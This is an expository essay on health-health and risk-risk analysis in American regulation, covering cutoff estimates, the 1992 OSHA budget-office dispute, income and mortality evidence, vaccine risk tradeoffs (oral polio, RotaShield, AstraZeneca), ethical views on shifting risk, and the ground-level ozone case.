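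*Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi 2017) updated the figures, using a VSL of $9.4 million from the US Department of Transportation. Health care accounts for 10.9 to 17.8 percent of Americans' income, depending on what is counted, and health spending rises by about 0.7 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the income share by 0.7 gives an m of 7.6 to 12.5 cents per dollar, and dividing the VSL by m gives a cutoff of $75 million to $123 million. The published version, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, has a midpoint of $108.5 million in 2019 dollars.

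In 1999 Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Viscusi adjusted the indirect method to include smoking, drinking and other habits that vary with income, which lowered the cutoff to $15 million. Broughel and Viscusi later left these habits out because the evidence on them conflicts. Some studies find that extra income leads people to smoke more, and deaths from illegal drugs rise at the start of the month, when benefit payments arrive. More recently, Broughel and Dustin Chambers used the direct method and estimated the cutoff at $38.6 million.

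| Estimate | Method | Cutoff ($ million) | Dollar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeney, 1990 (high end) | Direct | 7.25 | 1980 |
| Keeney, 1997 | Direct | 5 or 11.5, depending on who pays | 1991 |
| Viscusi | Indirect | 30–70 | 1990 |
| Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi | Indirect, with habits | 15 | 1990 |
| Broughel and Chambers | Direct | 38.6 | 2019 |
| Broughel and Viscusi | Indirect | 108.5 | 2019 |

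Inflation explains only part of the spread. In 2015 dollars, Keeney's $7.25 million becomes $18.8 million, and the middle of Viscusi's range becomes $84.5 million. Viscusi is an author of three of the six estimates, and the highest of those three is several times the lowest, mainly because of the decision about smoking and drinking.

### What the cutoff does to a verdict

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and directly saves 30 lives. Setting dollar years aside, three of these cutoffs give three different results.

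| Cutoff ($ million) | Deaths caused by the cost | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67 | −37 |
| 38.6 | 26 | +4 |
| 108.5 | 9 | +21 |

The rule costs about $33 million for each life it saves directly, so it causes more deaths than it prevents if a smaller cost is enough to cause one death. Published estimates of the cost that causes one death range from below $33 million to above it.

A cost-benefit analyst using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million would reject the rule without needing to know the cutoff, because the rule costs $1 billion and its benefits are worth $300 million. Under the indirect method, the cutoff is about ten times the VSL, so any rule that fails a health-health test costs at least about ten times what its benefits are worth and would also fail a cost-benefit test. The cutoff is this high because health-health analysis counts only the money people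 would have spent on their health, which is about a tenth of the cost. It ignores the rest, which they would have spent on things like holidays or a bigger house.

The health-health test therefore matters most when an agency is not allowed to weigh costs against benefits. Arnold (1995), in *On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation*, a draft written for the EPA, suggests that this was a large part of the test's appeal. Economists had often lost arguments against costly rules because the law did not allow or require agencies to compare dollars with health. Converting the dollars into deaths offered economists a way to argue against such rules without that comparison.

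### UAW v. OSHA

Health-health analysis became prominent in American law through a case about factory machines. In 1989 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule that generally required employers to lock machines off during repairs so that they could not start up and injure someone. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 122 deaths a year, and claimed that the law let it impose any feasible safety measure. In *International Union, UAW v. OSHA* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that claim and sent the rule back for a better explanation. The court suggested that OSHA could read the statute as requiring cost-benefit analysis.

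The union had assumed that cost-benefit analysis would protect workers less. Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the fuel-economy ruling a year later, added a separate opinion to dispute this. He argued that regulation reduces incomes and that "larger incomes enable people to lead safer lives". He cited Keeney's calculation that every $7.5 million in costs might cause one death, and another study in which a 1 percent rise in income was associated with a drop of about 0.05 percent in mortality.

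The two studies' estimates differ by more than the opinion suggests. In 1991 Americans had about $5 trillion of personal income, and about 2.2 million of them died. A 1 percent loss of income would have been $50 billion and, on the second study's figures, would have caused about 1,100 deaths. That is roughly $45 million per death, six times Keeney's figure.

Williams acknowledged that healthy people may earn more because they are healthy, and that education may improve both health and income. He concluded only that nobody should casually assume that stricter regulation always saves lives. OSHA defended the rule in its *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1993), and the same court upheld the rule in 1994 without testing the argument further.

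### The budget office's letter

The White House budget office reviews major rules before agencies issue them. In early 1992 OSHA sent it a proposed rule to limit workers' exposure to hundreds of airborne substances in farming, construction and the maritime industry. OSHA predicted that the rule would prevent 8 to 13 deaths and 31,000 illnesses a year, and that the stricter version would cost $163 million a year.

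On 10 March James MacRae, the acting head of the review office, suspended the review. In his letter, he divided $163 million by the $7.5 million per death in Williams's opinion and concluded that the rule would cause about 22 deaths a year, more than it prevented. He told OSHA to consider whether the cost would harm workers' health more than the cleaner air would improve it.

The letter caused an uproar. Reason's *Regulation* (1992), a sympathetic account, explains that if safety rules can kill, their critics can claim the moral high ground once held by their supporters. The Senate committee that oversees government operations held a hearing within days, and its chairman, John Glenn, asked the GAO to examine the method.

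GAO rejected the budget office's argument in July. It said that income and health were correlated, but that nobody had established how much of the link was causal. It also found Keeney's model incomplete, because the model relied on old data and covered deaths but not illnesses. Finally, it said the budget office had misused the model, whose results Keeney had presented as preliminary illustrations. Keeney told the auditors he thought the office had not applied the model appropriately, though he agreed with the spirit of the exercise.

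The fourth ground was legal. In 1981 the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress placed workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. Lower courts took this to mean that OSHA may not use cost-benefit analysis when it sets limits on toxic substances. GAO argued that the budget office had done a cost-benefit analysis under another name. It said a genuine risk-risk analysis would have compared the danger from dirty air with the danger of installing fans and exhaust hoods. Budget officials denied that they had done a cost-benefit analysis or applied any model, and said they had simply "raised questions".

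Broughel and Viscusi agree with the budget office on the legal point. They argue that a health-health analysis uses costs as an input but produces a number of deaths, and that no agency has a mandate to increase deaths. Their argument is persuasive if the agency can trust the number. But the statute protects employees, and many of the deaths in MacRae's calculation would have been among customers paying higher prices.

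Another of GAO's arguments is less convincing than it looks. GAO calculated that if construction workers bore their industry's whole share of the cost, each would lose $29 a year, and it considered a loss that small very unlikely to damage anyone's health. But many pollution rules remove a tiny risk from each of millions of people, and agencies add up those risks to count lives saved. If such small risks count, small losses can't be dismissed merely because they are small. Nobody knows whether a loss of $29 does a hundredth of the harm of a loss of $2,900, or none.

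The choice of cutoff was a bigger weakness. At a cutoff of $15 million, which Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi later estimated, the rule's cost would have caused about 11 deaths, which is within the range of deaths the rule would have prevented. At $50 million, the middle of Viscusi's range, the cost would have caused about three deaths, and the rule would have saved lives overall.

OSHA agreed to study the question. But within days of GAO's report, another appeals court struck down the general industry limits that OSHA had been trying to extend, because the agency had not justified the limit for each substance separately. The extension never took effect.

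### Does losing income shorten lives?

The first difficulty is that the money spent complying with a rule becomes someone else's income. When a builder buys an exhaust fan, the money goes to the people who make fans. The rule still has a cost, because those people could have been making something else, but some people gain while others lose. Arnold describes a rule that costs millions of consumers a trivial amount each and raises the pay of a small number of poorer workers. Such a rule might have a positive effect on health. Portney and Stavins (1994), in *Regulatory Review of Environmental Policy*, make a similar point about the shifts in spending that a rule causes. The benefits of a rule can also raise incomes. OSHA expected its limits to prevent 12,000 illnesses a year that would have kept people off work, but MacRae's calculation left out the wages those people would have kept.

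Reverse causation also complicates the direct method, since people who fall ill often lose their jobs and savings. In a 1999 review, the economist James Smith found that this explains a significant part of the health gap between rich and poor. Other characteristics, such as education, may both raise income and lengthen life. When Kerry Smith and colleagues added more controls to an analysis comparing countries, the effect of income fell to a tenth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant.

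Lotteries offer a cleaner test because chance decides who gets the money. David Cesarini and colleagues followed Swedish lottery players and found no evidence that winning made adults live longer. They could rule out an effect one-sixth as large as the gap in death rates between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest. An earlier, smaller Swedish study had found that winners were less likely to die. A change in American pension law gave people born just before 1917 larger pensions than people born just after, and those with the larger pensions died at a higher rate.

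John Graham and colleagues reported in 1992 that lasting and temporary changes in income have very different effects on health. A family that expects its income to recover can draw on its savings and keep seeing the doctor. Most rules impose part of their cost once, when firms buy equipment, and Arnold doubts that the resulting losses of income are permanent.

The most surprising evidence comes from recessions, when death rates have tended to fall. Christopher Ruhm's 2000 article *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* compared American states over two decades and found that when unemployment rose by one percentage point, deaths fell by about half a percent. Suicides rose, but deaths from most other major causes, including car crashes and heart disease, fell. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues later compared areas that the Great Recession of 2007–09 hit hard with those it hit less hard. They estimated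 that a rise in unemployment as large as the national one lowered the death rate by 2.3 percent for at least ten years.

A rough calculation shows that this fits the direct estimates badly. American output fell by about 4 percent in that recession, or about $600 billion a year. At the cutoff of one death per $38.6 million, that loss should have caused more than 15,000 extra deaths a year, whereas a 2.3 percent fall in the death rate means about 55,000 fewer.

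But a recession isn't a clean test of how lost income affects death rates, because people also drive less and factories pollute less. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute most of the fall in deaths to such effects of lower economic activity, with cleaner air an important part. A regulation can raise prices without reducing driving or pollution. And people who lose their jobs can die at higher rates even while the overall death rate falls. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year afterwards, and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later.

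The evidence for health-health analysis is therefore strongest when a rule closes a plant and weakest when it adds a few dollars to everyone's bills. Portney and Stavins reached a similar conclusion. They accepted that the net effect on health is what counts, but they expected only large income losses to harm health and doubted that the method would be very useful for most environmental rules.

### How defenders reply

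Broughel and Viscusi answer that the effect can't be zero. If some of what people spend on staying alive works, taking income away must cause some deaths. Small losses count too, because a tiny extra risk to each of 300 million people can add up to several deaths. They point out that Keeney found little difference in total deaths whether costs were concentrated on one industry or spread across society.

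They also think the studies that find no effect cover the wrong periods and people. Most cover only a few years, and many cover only adults, although money may matter most in childhood. A poorer child may get less schooling and have worse health throughout life. If so, studies that adjust for education remove part of the effect of income, because income protects health partly through education. One study of Native American casinos found that death rates in the surrounding county were 2 percent lower four or more years after a casino opened. But a casino brings jobs as well as cash, so this doesn't isolate the effect of income either.

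The long-run argument makes the effect harder to dismiss but doesn't show how large it is. To estimate its size, Broughel and Viscusi use the indirect method, which avoids the problem of correlation by assuming that people buy health care sensibly and that the last dollar they spend on it works. If that dollar does half as much good as people believe, the true cutoff is twice as high. Broughel and Baxter (2021), in *Mortality Risk Analysis for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Occupational Exposure*, concede that some health spending isn't very effective, but add that people also buy safety in other forms, such as better cars, which would lower the cutoff.

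Defenders finally reply that the method is only a screen for the very worst rules. This is true on the indirect estimates, but then very few rules fail. Broughel and Viscusi applied their cutoff to nine EPA air pollution rules costing between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved, and all nine passed on the central estimates. More rules fail with lower cutoffs. Robert Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi examined 24 federal rules in 2000 and estimated that most of them increased deaths, although the 24 together reduced them. So the cutoffs that many rules would fail tend to come from the disputed correlations or from the mixed evidence on smoking and drinking.

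The method can favour a rule, as it did with a proposed ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico. Fred Kuchler and colleagues estimated that the ban would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning. Using Keeney's 1997 figures, they calculated that the fishermen's lost income would cause 8 to 12. The ban passed the test even with a low cutoff. The losses would also have been concentrated in a small group, and the link between income and health is easiest to believe in such cases.

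Broughel and Baxter extended the method over time in their analysis of OSHA's 2021 rule on COVID-19 in health care workplaces, which OSHA expected to cost $4 billion and save 776 lives. They calculated that the rule would at first save 735 lives on balance. But part of the $4 billion would otherwise have been invested, and they assumed that those investments would grow by 5.6 percent a year while the cutoff grew by only 1.25 percent. On these assumptions, the rule would have caused more deaths than it prevented after 69 years, and after a century the net loss would be 2,134 lives.

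Under those assumptions, every rule with a net cost eventually increases deaths, however many people it saves first. So would any private purchase that left someone with less to invest. Because everything fails this test, a regulator can't use it to decide which rules to drop. The result comes almost entirely from the gap between two growth rates, which Broughel and Baxter extend over a century.

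### Lost resources and side effects

Wiener argues that these deaths differ in kind from countervailing risks, and he explains the difference with two problems hospitals face. One is *triage*, deciding whom to treat first when there aren't enough doctors or beds, so that treating one patient takes resources away from another. The other is side effects. A drug can injure the person who takes it even when the hospital has enough resources to treat everyone.

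Health-health analysis deals with the first problem. When a firm spends money on exhaust fans, someone else can't spend that money on a doctor. Wiener calls this "riskizing costs" because it expresses the cost side of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis in deaths. Countervailing risks belong to the second problem, and they would remain even if the measure were free. A free vaccine still makes a few people ill. Sealing a house to reduce energy use can save its owner money but trap polluted air indoors.

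His example of a morning shower shows that the two can move in opposite directions. A shower uses time and hot water that could have gone to something else, and it carries a small risk of slipping in the tub. About 300 Americans a year died in tubs when he was writing. Someone who showers faster saves time and water but may be more likely to slip.

The distinction affects how an analyst should add up a rule's effects. A cost-benefit analysis of the $1 billion rule already subtracts $1 billion, which includes the health care that people could no longer afford. An analyst who also subtracts the nine deaths that the cost causes, at about $10 million each, counts $90 million twice. Arnold makes the general point that if one put a price on everything a person gives up because of a rule, including health, the total would equal the income that person lost. The price of an airbag, by contrast, doesn't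 include the deaths of children killed by airbags, so an analyst has to count those separately.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1994), in *The Fatality and Injury Costs of Expenditures*, examined injuries and deaths among the workers who make and install the equipment that a rule requires. This harm grows with spending, as in triage, but it comes from the work itself and not from anyone's loss of income. They valued it at 3 to 4 percent of a programme's cost, or $30 million to $40 million for a $1 billion rule, with injuries accounting for more of it than deaths. This gross figure doesn't subtract the risks the workers would have faced in other jobs.

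Inconsistent use of the terms has blurred the distinction. The budget office called its 1992 calculation "risk-risk" analysis, and Sunstein uses "health-health tradeoffs" for side effects of every kind. Health-health analysis is much narrower than the study of side effects in that it covers only harm caused by lost income. It is also broader, because it applies to any government action that lowers incomes, including a rise in interest rates, though critics charge that people use such tools only against regulation.

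Wiener worries about what agencies will do if they confuse the deaths attributed to a rule's cost with the harm from its side effects. Agencies have long estimated what their rules cost in dollars but have usually neglected side effects. An agency that thinks "risk-risk analysis" means converting those dollars into deaths could complete the analysis without considering whether, for example, an airbag might strike a child.

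## When the risk moves to other people

Early passenger airbags killed children but saved more adults, so they passed a net-risk test. A surgeon deciding whether to remove a tumour makes a similar comparison, but the same patient faces both risks. The children in the front seat gained nothing from the adults' survival. Anyone who subtracts the deaths from the lives saved needs a reason to think that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

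### The same total, distributed differently

Suppose a measure in a town of a million people prevents 100 deaths and causes 10. If everyone faces both risks equally, the measure cuts each person's chance of dying from 100 in a million to 10 in a million, so everyone has a reason to want it.

The ten deaths might instead occur among workers who know the danger and carry out the measure anyway. Wiener notes that crews who clean up waste sites may take their risks more voluntarily than people living nearby do, and that their pay is more likely to reflect the danger. Their consent means less if they had no other job to go to.

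Or the 100 people saved might all live in the northern half of the town, and the ten who die might all live in the southern half, which the original hazard never reached. A southerner's risk then rises from zero to 20 in a million, though people in the south gain nothing and weren't consulted.

A net-risk test gives the same answer each time because the town's total is the same. A stricter rule would require the measure to prevent at least as many deaths as it causes within each group. The measure fails that rule in the southern half of the town, where it causes ten more deaths than it prevents.

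Another reason to look at groups separately is that, as Sunstein warns, an interest group may seek a rule because it shifts a risk onto somebody else, such as a competitor.

### Oral polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. The virus multiplies in the gut, produces strong immunity there, and then spreads to other people, immunising some of them. Very rarely, it regains the ability to attack nerves and paralyses the vaccinated child or someone who catches it from that child. CDC's *Poliomyelitis Prevention in the United States* puts the risk at one case of paralysis per 2.4 million doses and lists who the victims were in 1980–95.

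| People paralysed by the vaccine virus | Cases |
|---|---|
| Healthy recipients | 52 |
| Healthy close contacts of recipients | 41 |
| Others in the community | 7 |
| Recipients and contacts with immune disorders | 32 |

Of the 100 people without immune disorders, 48 had caught the virus from someone else.

In 1952, when polio paralysed more than 20,000 Americans, almost anyone who might catch the vaccine virus was also in danger from the wild one. But nobody has caught wild polio from a source within the United States since 1979. After that, the vaccine protected Americans only against imported virus, while still paralysing eight or nine people a year.

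An injected vaccine made from killed virus can't cause polio, and Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands relied on it. The United States didn't switch completely until 2000. Its advisers had worried that the injected vaccine gives weaker immunity in the gut, so imported virus might spread more easily. They had also worried that parents facing extra injections might skip other vaccines. By 1999 both worries had faded. Reported polio cases worldwide had fallen by 82 percent in ten years. In Oklahoma, 80 percent of children were up to date with their vaccines whether they had started with drops or injections.

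For three years before the full switch, children were supposed to get two injections and then two oral doses. CDC expected this schedule to prevent 95 percent of the cases among recipients, but said only that it would at least halve the total, because vaccinated children could still pass the virus to others. Parents could also choose injections alone. The interim schedule therefore did more for the families choosing the vaccine than for their contacts, who had no say in the choice.

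Whether the oral vaccine does more good than harm depends on what it is compared with. Compared with no vaccine, it prevented far more paralysis than it caused, but by the late 1990s it was doing Americans more harm than good compared with the injected vaccine. The same advisers still recommended it for countries where polio was circulating, but there, too, it can harm people who never took it. In 2000, CDC wrote that nobody had documented an outbreak caused by the vaccine virus. One began in Haiti and the Dominican Republic within months, and in most years since 2017 such outbreaks have paralysed more people worldwide than wild polio has.

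### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, reached the American market in 1998. By July 1999, doctors had reported intussusception, a folding of the bowel that can kill, in 15 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer, Wyeth, stopped distributing the vaccine, and that October the government's advisers withdrew their recommendation.

The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* reconstructs the choice from what was known at the time. It assumes that 3 million infants a year would have received the vaccine, that it would have caused intussusception in one of every 7,000, and that 1.3 percent of those cases would have been fatal.

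| Deaths per year in the United States | With RotaShield | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| From rotavirus | 9.8 | 30 |
| From the vaccine | 5.5 | 0 |
| Total | about 15 | 30 |

The vaccine would have had to cause intussusception in about one infant in 1,900 to bring the total back to 30. The highest estimate of the risk in 1999 was one in 4,670, and later estimates were lower.

This was mostly a trade between risks to the same child. Thirty deaths among 4 million births is 7.5 per million. A vaccine that works 90 percent of the time prevents about 6.8 of those deaths and causes about 1.9 others, so the average infant was safer with it. RotaShield still lost its recommendation. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) draws on committee transcripts and interviews with former officials to help explain why. It concludes that officials feared for public confidence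 in vaccination as a whole, at a time of several unrelated vaccine scares. If keeping RotaShield had led even a small share of parents to refuse the measles vaccine, the extra measles deaths could have offset the 15 lives saved, but nobody estimated how likely that was.

The people who lost most from the withdrawal lived outside the United States. Rotavirus was killing about 600,000 children a year, nearly all in poor countries. VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* describes a worst-case calculation by the bioethicist Charles Weijer, in which RotaShield would have caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year worldwide. Preventing just one in 200 rotavirus deaths would have offset them. The American advisers said in CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* that their decision might not apply where the disease killed more children, but Wyeth had stopped making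 the vaccine.

Nobody had tested RotaShield in Africa or Asia, where oral vaccines often work less well, so its benefit there was uncertain. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, call the withdrawal prudent for the United States but say that the failure to test and use the vaccine elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. That figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes that poor countries would have adopted RotaShield quickly. By July 2011, no low-income country had adopted either of the two safer vaccines that replaced it. It is much clearer that not using the vaccine in poor countries did net harm than how much harm it did. Clark, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, modelled the newer vaccines in 135 poorer countries and found that they could prevent about 74,000 deaths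 and cause 201 among the children born in one year.

### Age limits on the AstraZeneca vaccine

By the end of March 2021, Britain had given 20 million doses of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Its medicines regulator had received 79 reports of an unusual kind of blood clot in recipients, 19 of them fatal. The clots were more common in younger adults, who faced the least risk from COVID-19. Statisticians at Cambridge's Winton Centre compared the two risks by age, assuming the low infection rates of that spring.

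| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented in 16 weeks, per 100,000 people | Serious clots caused, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

If the age groups were the same size, the vaccine would prevent 11 admissions for every clot it caused. For people in their twenties, the clots outnumbered the admissions prevented. On 7 April, Britain's vaccination committee advised offering adults under 30 a different vaccine, and a month later it extended the advice to adults under 40.

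The table counts only benefits to the person vaccinated. Among 100,000 people in their twenties, the clots caused by the vaccine would outnumber the intensive care admissions it prevented by 0.3. If vaccinating them also kept one parent or colleague out of intensive care, the total harm would fall. With no other vaccine available, a net-risk test would probably have favoured giving young adults a vaccine that was, on balance, slightly bad for them. Britain could avoid that choice because it had the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The committee's advice for people in their thirties applied only if an alternative was available without a substantial delay.

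An age limit also needs revising when the danger from the virus changes. At the infection rates of Britain's winter peak, the first figure in the table would have been 6.9 instead of 0.8. Australia had advised people under 60 to have Pfizer's vaccine, which was scarce. When the Delta variant spread through Sydney in July 2021, Australia's advisers told all adults there to strongly consider any available vaccine, including AstraZeneca's.

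### Whether gains to some can outweigh losses to others

The aggregative view holds that the right option is the one with the fewest expected deaths, whoever dies. The economist John Harsanyi defended this kind of reasoning by arguing that people who didn't know which group they would belong to would choose the option with the fewest expected deaths, because it gives each of them the best chance of surviving. On this view, the United States should have kept RotaShield unless the damage to public confidence would have caused more than about 15 deaths a year.

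But people often do know which group they are in, and then accepting the argument requires the losers to pretend that they don't. RotaShield would have cut deaths from 30 to 15. A measure that saved 30 adults by killing 15 infants who had never been in danger would have the same net effect on deaths. The philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up welfare in this way ignores that people are separate, since no single person enjoys the total.

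Rights-based views start from the person exposed to a risk. In *Rights Against Risks* (1986), the law professor Christopher Schroeder argued that people's claims to bodily security limit what others may do to them for a larger total benefit. Someone paralysed by a neighbour's polio vaccine has about the clearest complaint of this kind, because they neither took the vaccine nor agreed to the danger. Answering that complaint by pointing to people saved elsewhere treats the victim's safety as a resource for others.

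Taken strictly, though, a right against risk would prohibit almost everything. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and an unvaccinated child can also infect a neighbour with polio. Defenders of the right can exempt very small risks, but then they need a reason for where they set the threshold, which is usually the activity's benefit. They can also exempt risks that people impose on one another equally. That would cover most families who used the oral vaccine, since each child could infect the others, but not a person with an immune disorder, who faced far more danger than anyone else.

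Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They compare complaints one person at a time, so many small benefits can't add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. For risks, the verdict depends largely on whether they compare complaints before or after the outcomes are known. Johann Frick argued in 2015 for judging each person's prospects beforehand. By that standard RotaShield was acceptable, because it improved the average infant's prospects. Judged afterwards, the parents of a child killed by the vaccine have the strongest possible complaint. But the victims of air travel and road building would have equally strong complaints, and few people would ban either activity.

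Judging beforehand is also difficult, because a person's prospects depend on what anyone happens to know. CDC estimated that the oral polio vaccine was 3,200 to 6,800 times as dangerous for children with certain immune disorders as for healthy ones. Doctors often hadn't diagnosed the disorder by two months of age, when the first dose was due. Before the diagnosis, such a child's risk looks the same as any other child's, so the parents have no special complaint. A blood test that revealed the disorder would give them a very strong one, even though the danger hadn't changed. Whoever imposes the risk therefore benefits from not knowing, unless there is also a duty to find out.

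### What regulators do about it

Regulators rarely adopt any of these theories whole. They usually compare totals but add protections for the people who might lose.

*Subgroup analysis* calculates benefits and harms separately for each group, as in the AstraZeneca table. It can justify loosening a restriction as well as tightening one. The manufacturers of the newer rotavirus vaccines set maximum ages for each dose to limit intussusception. In poor countries, where many children get their vaccines late, those limits would have left some children unprotected. A 2012 analysis found that dropping the limits would prevent 154 deaths for each death it caused, and the World Health Organization advised those countries to ignore them.

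Regulators can also set a separate limit for the worst-off group. EPA's 1989 rules on benzene, a carcinogen, set about 1 in 10,000 as the highest lifetime cancer risk that the most exposed person should normally face. The agency then tried to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. This amounts to choosing the lowest total risk among the options that leave nobody above a ceiling. Such limits can block trades that would make people safer overall. A 1980s Cato Institute article objected that a nuclear plant could not release more radiation in return for paying local dentists to replace their old X-ray machines, even if the town's total exposure fell. But that trade would have moved some risk from the dentists' patients to the plant's neighbours, who would not all have been the same people.

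Consent works best when people decide about their own bodies. American parents receive an information sheet before each vaccination, and the National Academies' committee estimated that 80 to 90 percent understood they could refuse. It added that refusal may keep a child out of school, which makes the choice less free. The child doesn't consent, and neither do the people the child might infect.

Governments can compensate the people a risk moves to. A 1986 American law created a fund that pays for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, and it explicitly covers anyone who catches polio from a recipient of the oral vaccine. The money comes from a vaccine tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. At one case of paralysis per 2.4 million doses, the tax on oral polio vaccine would raise $1.8 million per case. Britain pays a fixed £120,000, and only to people it judges at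 least 60 percent disabled, so some people who were badly hurt by the AstraZeneca vaccine got nothing.

A fund doesn't change the number of deaths, but it makes those who benefit from a measure compensate those it injures. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who took rights very seriously, considered allowing some risky activities if people were compensated. But money can't restore a child's life, and compensating people afterwards isn't the same as getting their consent. A fund also works only if there are few victims at a time and everyone else is still there to pay.

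## Counting both sides evenly, and knowing when to stop

A safety measure can also reduce dangers it wasn't meant to address. The United States limited carbon monoxide in car exhaust to make outdoor air cleaner, but the limits also made a car idling in a closed garage less deadly. M. Shelef reported in 1994 that cars built in 1989 gave off less than one-sixtieth as much carbon monoxide when idling as cars built in 1967, and that accidental deaths from exhaust had fallen by about half.

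A net-risk test has to include such ancillary benefits as well as the harms. Rascoff and Revesz argue that American regulators, judges and scholars had mostly counted only the harms.

### How the count becomes lopsided

Part of their explanation is historical. Risk tradeoff analysis gained influence after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and again after Republicans won Congress in 1994, when many politicians wanted less regulation. People who took up the method for this reason looked for harmful side effects and found them. The 1990s bills on "substitution risks" would not have required agencies to report ancillary benefits.

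Agencies tend to neglect both harmful and beneficial side effects, because each agency has its own statute and specialists. Rascoff and Revesz argue that the bias arises when others review an agency's work. The White House budget office had mostly used its reviews to restrain regulation, so it asked about overlooked harms and seldom about overlooked benefits.

In court, the bias comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. Suppose an agency issues a rule to prevent 100 deaths but overlooks one side effect that causes 20 deaths and another that prevents 30, so the rule prevents 110 deaths on net. A manufacturer can sue over the 20 deaths, but the agency's lawyers can't reply with the 30, because the agency never relied on them. Raising them could even hurt the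 agency's case by showing that it missed another relevant factor.

The two sides also have different incentives to sue. A court that finds a rule poorly justified usually cancels it while the agency reconsiders, which brings back the older, normally weaker rule. A manufacturer gains time even if the agency later issues the same rule again. An environmental group that sues because the rule is too weak would get an even weaker one in the meantime. The weaker rule could last, because one study found that agencies reaffirmed their original decision in only 20 to 25 percent of the cases that courts sent back. Judges can leave a rule in force while the agency repairs it, but this was still the exception when Rascoff and Revesz were writing.

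John Graham, who ran the budget office's regulatory reviews from 2001 to 2006, argues in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that review doesn't only weaken rules. In his experience, weighing benefits against costs also protected and advanced lifesaving rules, such as limits on diesel exhaust and coal plant pollution, even in a pro-business administration. He also introduced the "prompt letter", which urges an agency to consider a new rule. The first two, in September 2001, concerned trans fat labels on food and defibrillators in workplaces. So the budget office's bias can change with the people who run it, but the court doctrines apply whoever is in office.

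### Are helpful side effects rarer?

In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener acknowledged "coincident risk reductions" but expected them to be less common than countervailing risks. They reasoned that organised groups press officials to remove a danger, and officials may shift it onto people who have no voice in the decision, while no similar pressure produces unexpected benefits. They also thought that an official who noticed that a rule would help a group that had not backed it would either ask that group for political support or trim the rule.

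Rascoff and Revesz answer that this explains only harms that lobbying shifts to a different population, not a drug's side effects on the person who takes it. They also doubt that officials would work to remove a side benefit, which is often impossible anyway. For example, a power plant that burns less coal to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions will also emit less carbon dioxide. Lobbyists have good reason to advertise such benefits, which attract allies.

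Medicine offers many examples of unexpected benefits. Doctors first used aspirin against pain and fever, and later to prevent heart attacks. American regulators approved even thalidomide in 1998, to treat a painful complication of leprosy. Drug regulators require companies to report injuries promptly but have no comparable system for collecting unexpected benefits, so a list of a drug's known side effects will make it look worse than it is.

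Dallas Burtraw and colleagues modelled a tax of $25 per tonne of carbon on American electricity producers. They found that, besides reducing carbon emissions, the tax would bring benefits worth $13 to $14 for each tonne of carbon avoided, or about half the tax. Part of this was better health from a fall in other pollutants, and part was money that companies would no longer need to spend on other pollution controls.

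These examples show that ancillary benefits exist and can be large, but not that they are as common as countervailing risks. For one category, the opposite of the lulling effect, Rascoff and Revesz offer only hypothetical cases, such as a ban on phoning while driving that also discourages drivers from eating at the wheel. Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on equal frequency, though, because if ancillary benefits are rare, an analyst who looks for them will find few.

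### Ground-level ozone

High in the atmosphere, ozone protects people from the sun's ultraviolet light. Near the ground, it is the main ingredient of smog and damages the lungs, but it still absorbs some ultraviolet light. When EPA tightened its limit on ground-level ozone in 1997, industry groups sued, arguing among other things that less ozone would let through more ultraviolet light and so cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

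EPA had refused to count ozone's protection against ultraviolet light. It argued that the Clean Air Act told it to study ozone only as a pollutant, that another part of the Act dealt with ultraviolet light, and that nobody could measure the effect well enough. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this reading of the Act. The Act required EPA to consider "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant, and the court thought it "bizarre" that a health law would make the agency look at only half of them. It ordered EPA to study the question.

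The Supreme Court overturned other parts of the ruling in 2001, but EPA had not appealed this part. Justice Stephen Breyer cited it with approval, writing that public health does not require a rule likely to do more harm to health than good.

EPA drafted a response in the last days of the Clinton administration. The Bush administration proposed a similar one in November 2001, and EPA made it final in January 2003. The agency kept the 1997 limit because it concluded that any change in people's exposure to ultraviolet light would probably be very small, and that the evidence was too uncertain to justify weaker protection for the lungs.

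The economists Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht objected that EPA had given the scientific evidence too little weight. They pointed out that the agency had not updated its risk assessments in the twenty months after the ruling. Lutter was an author of two studies that the industry groups relied on.

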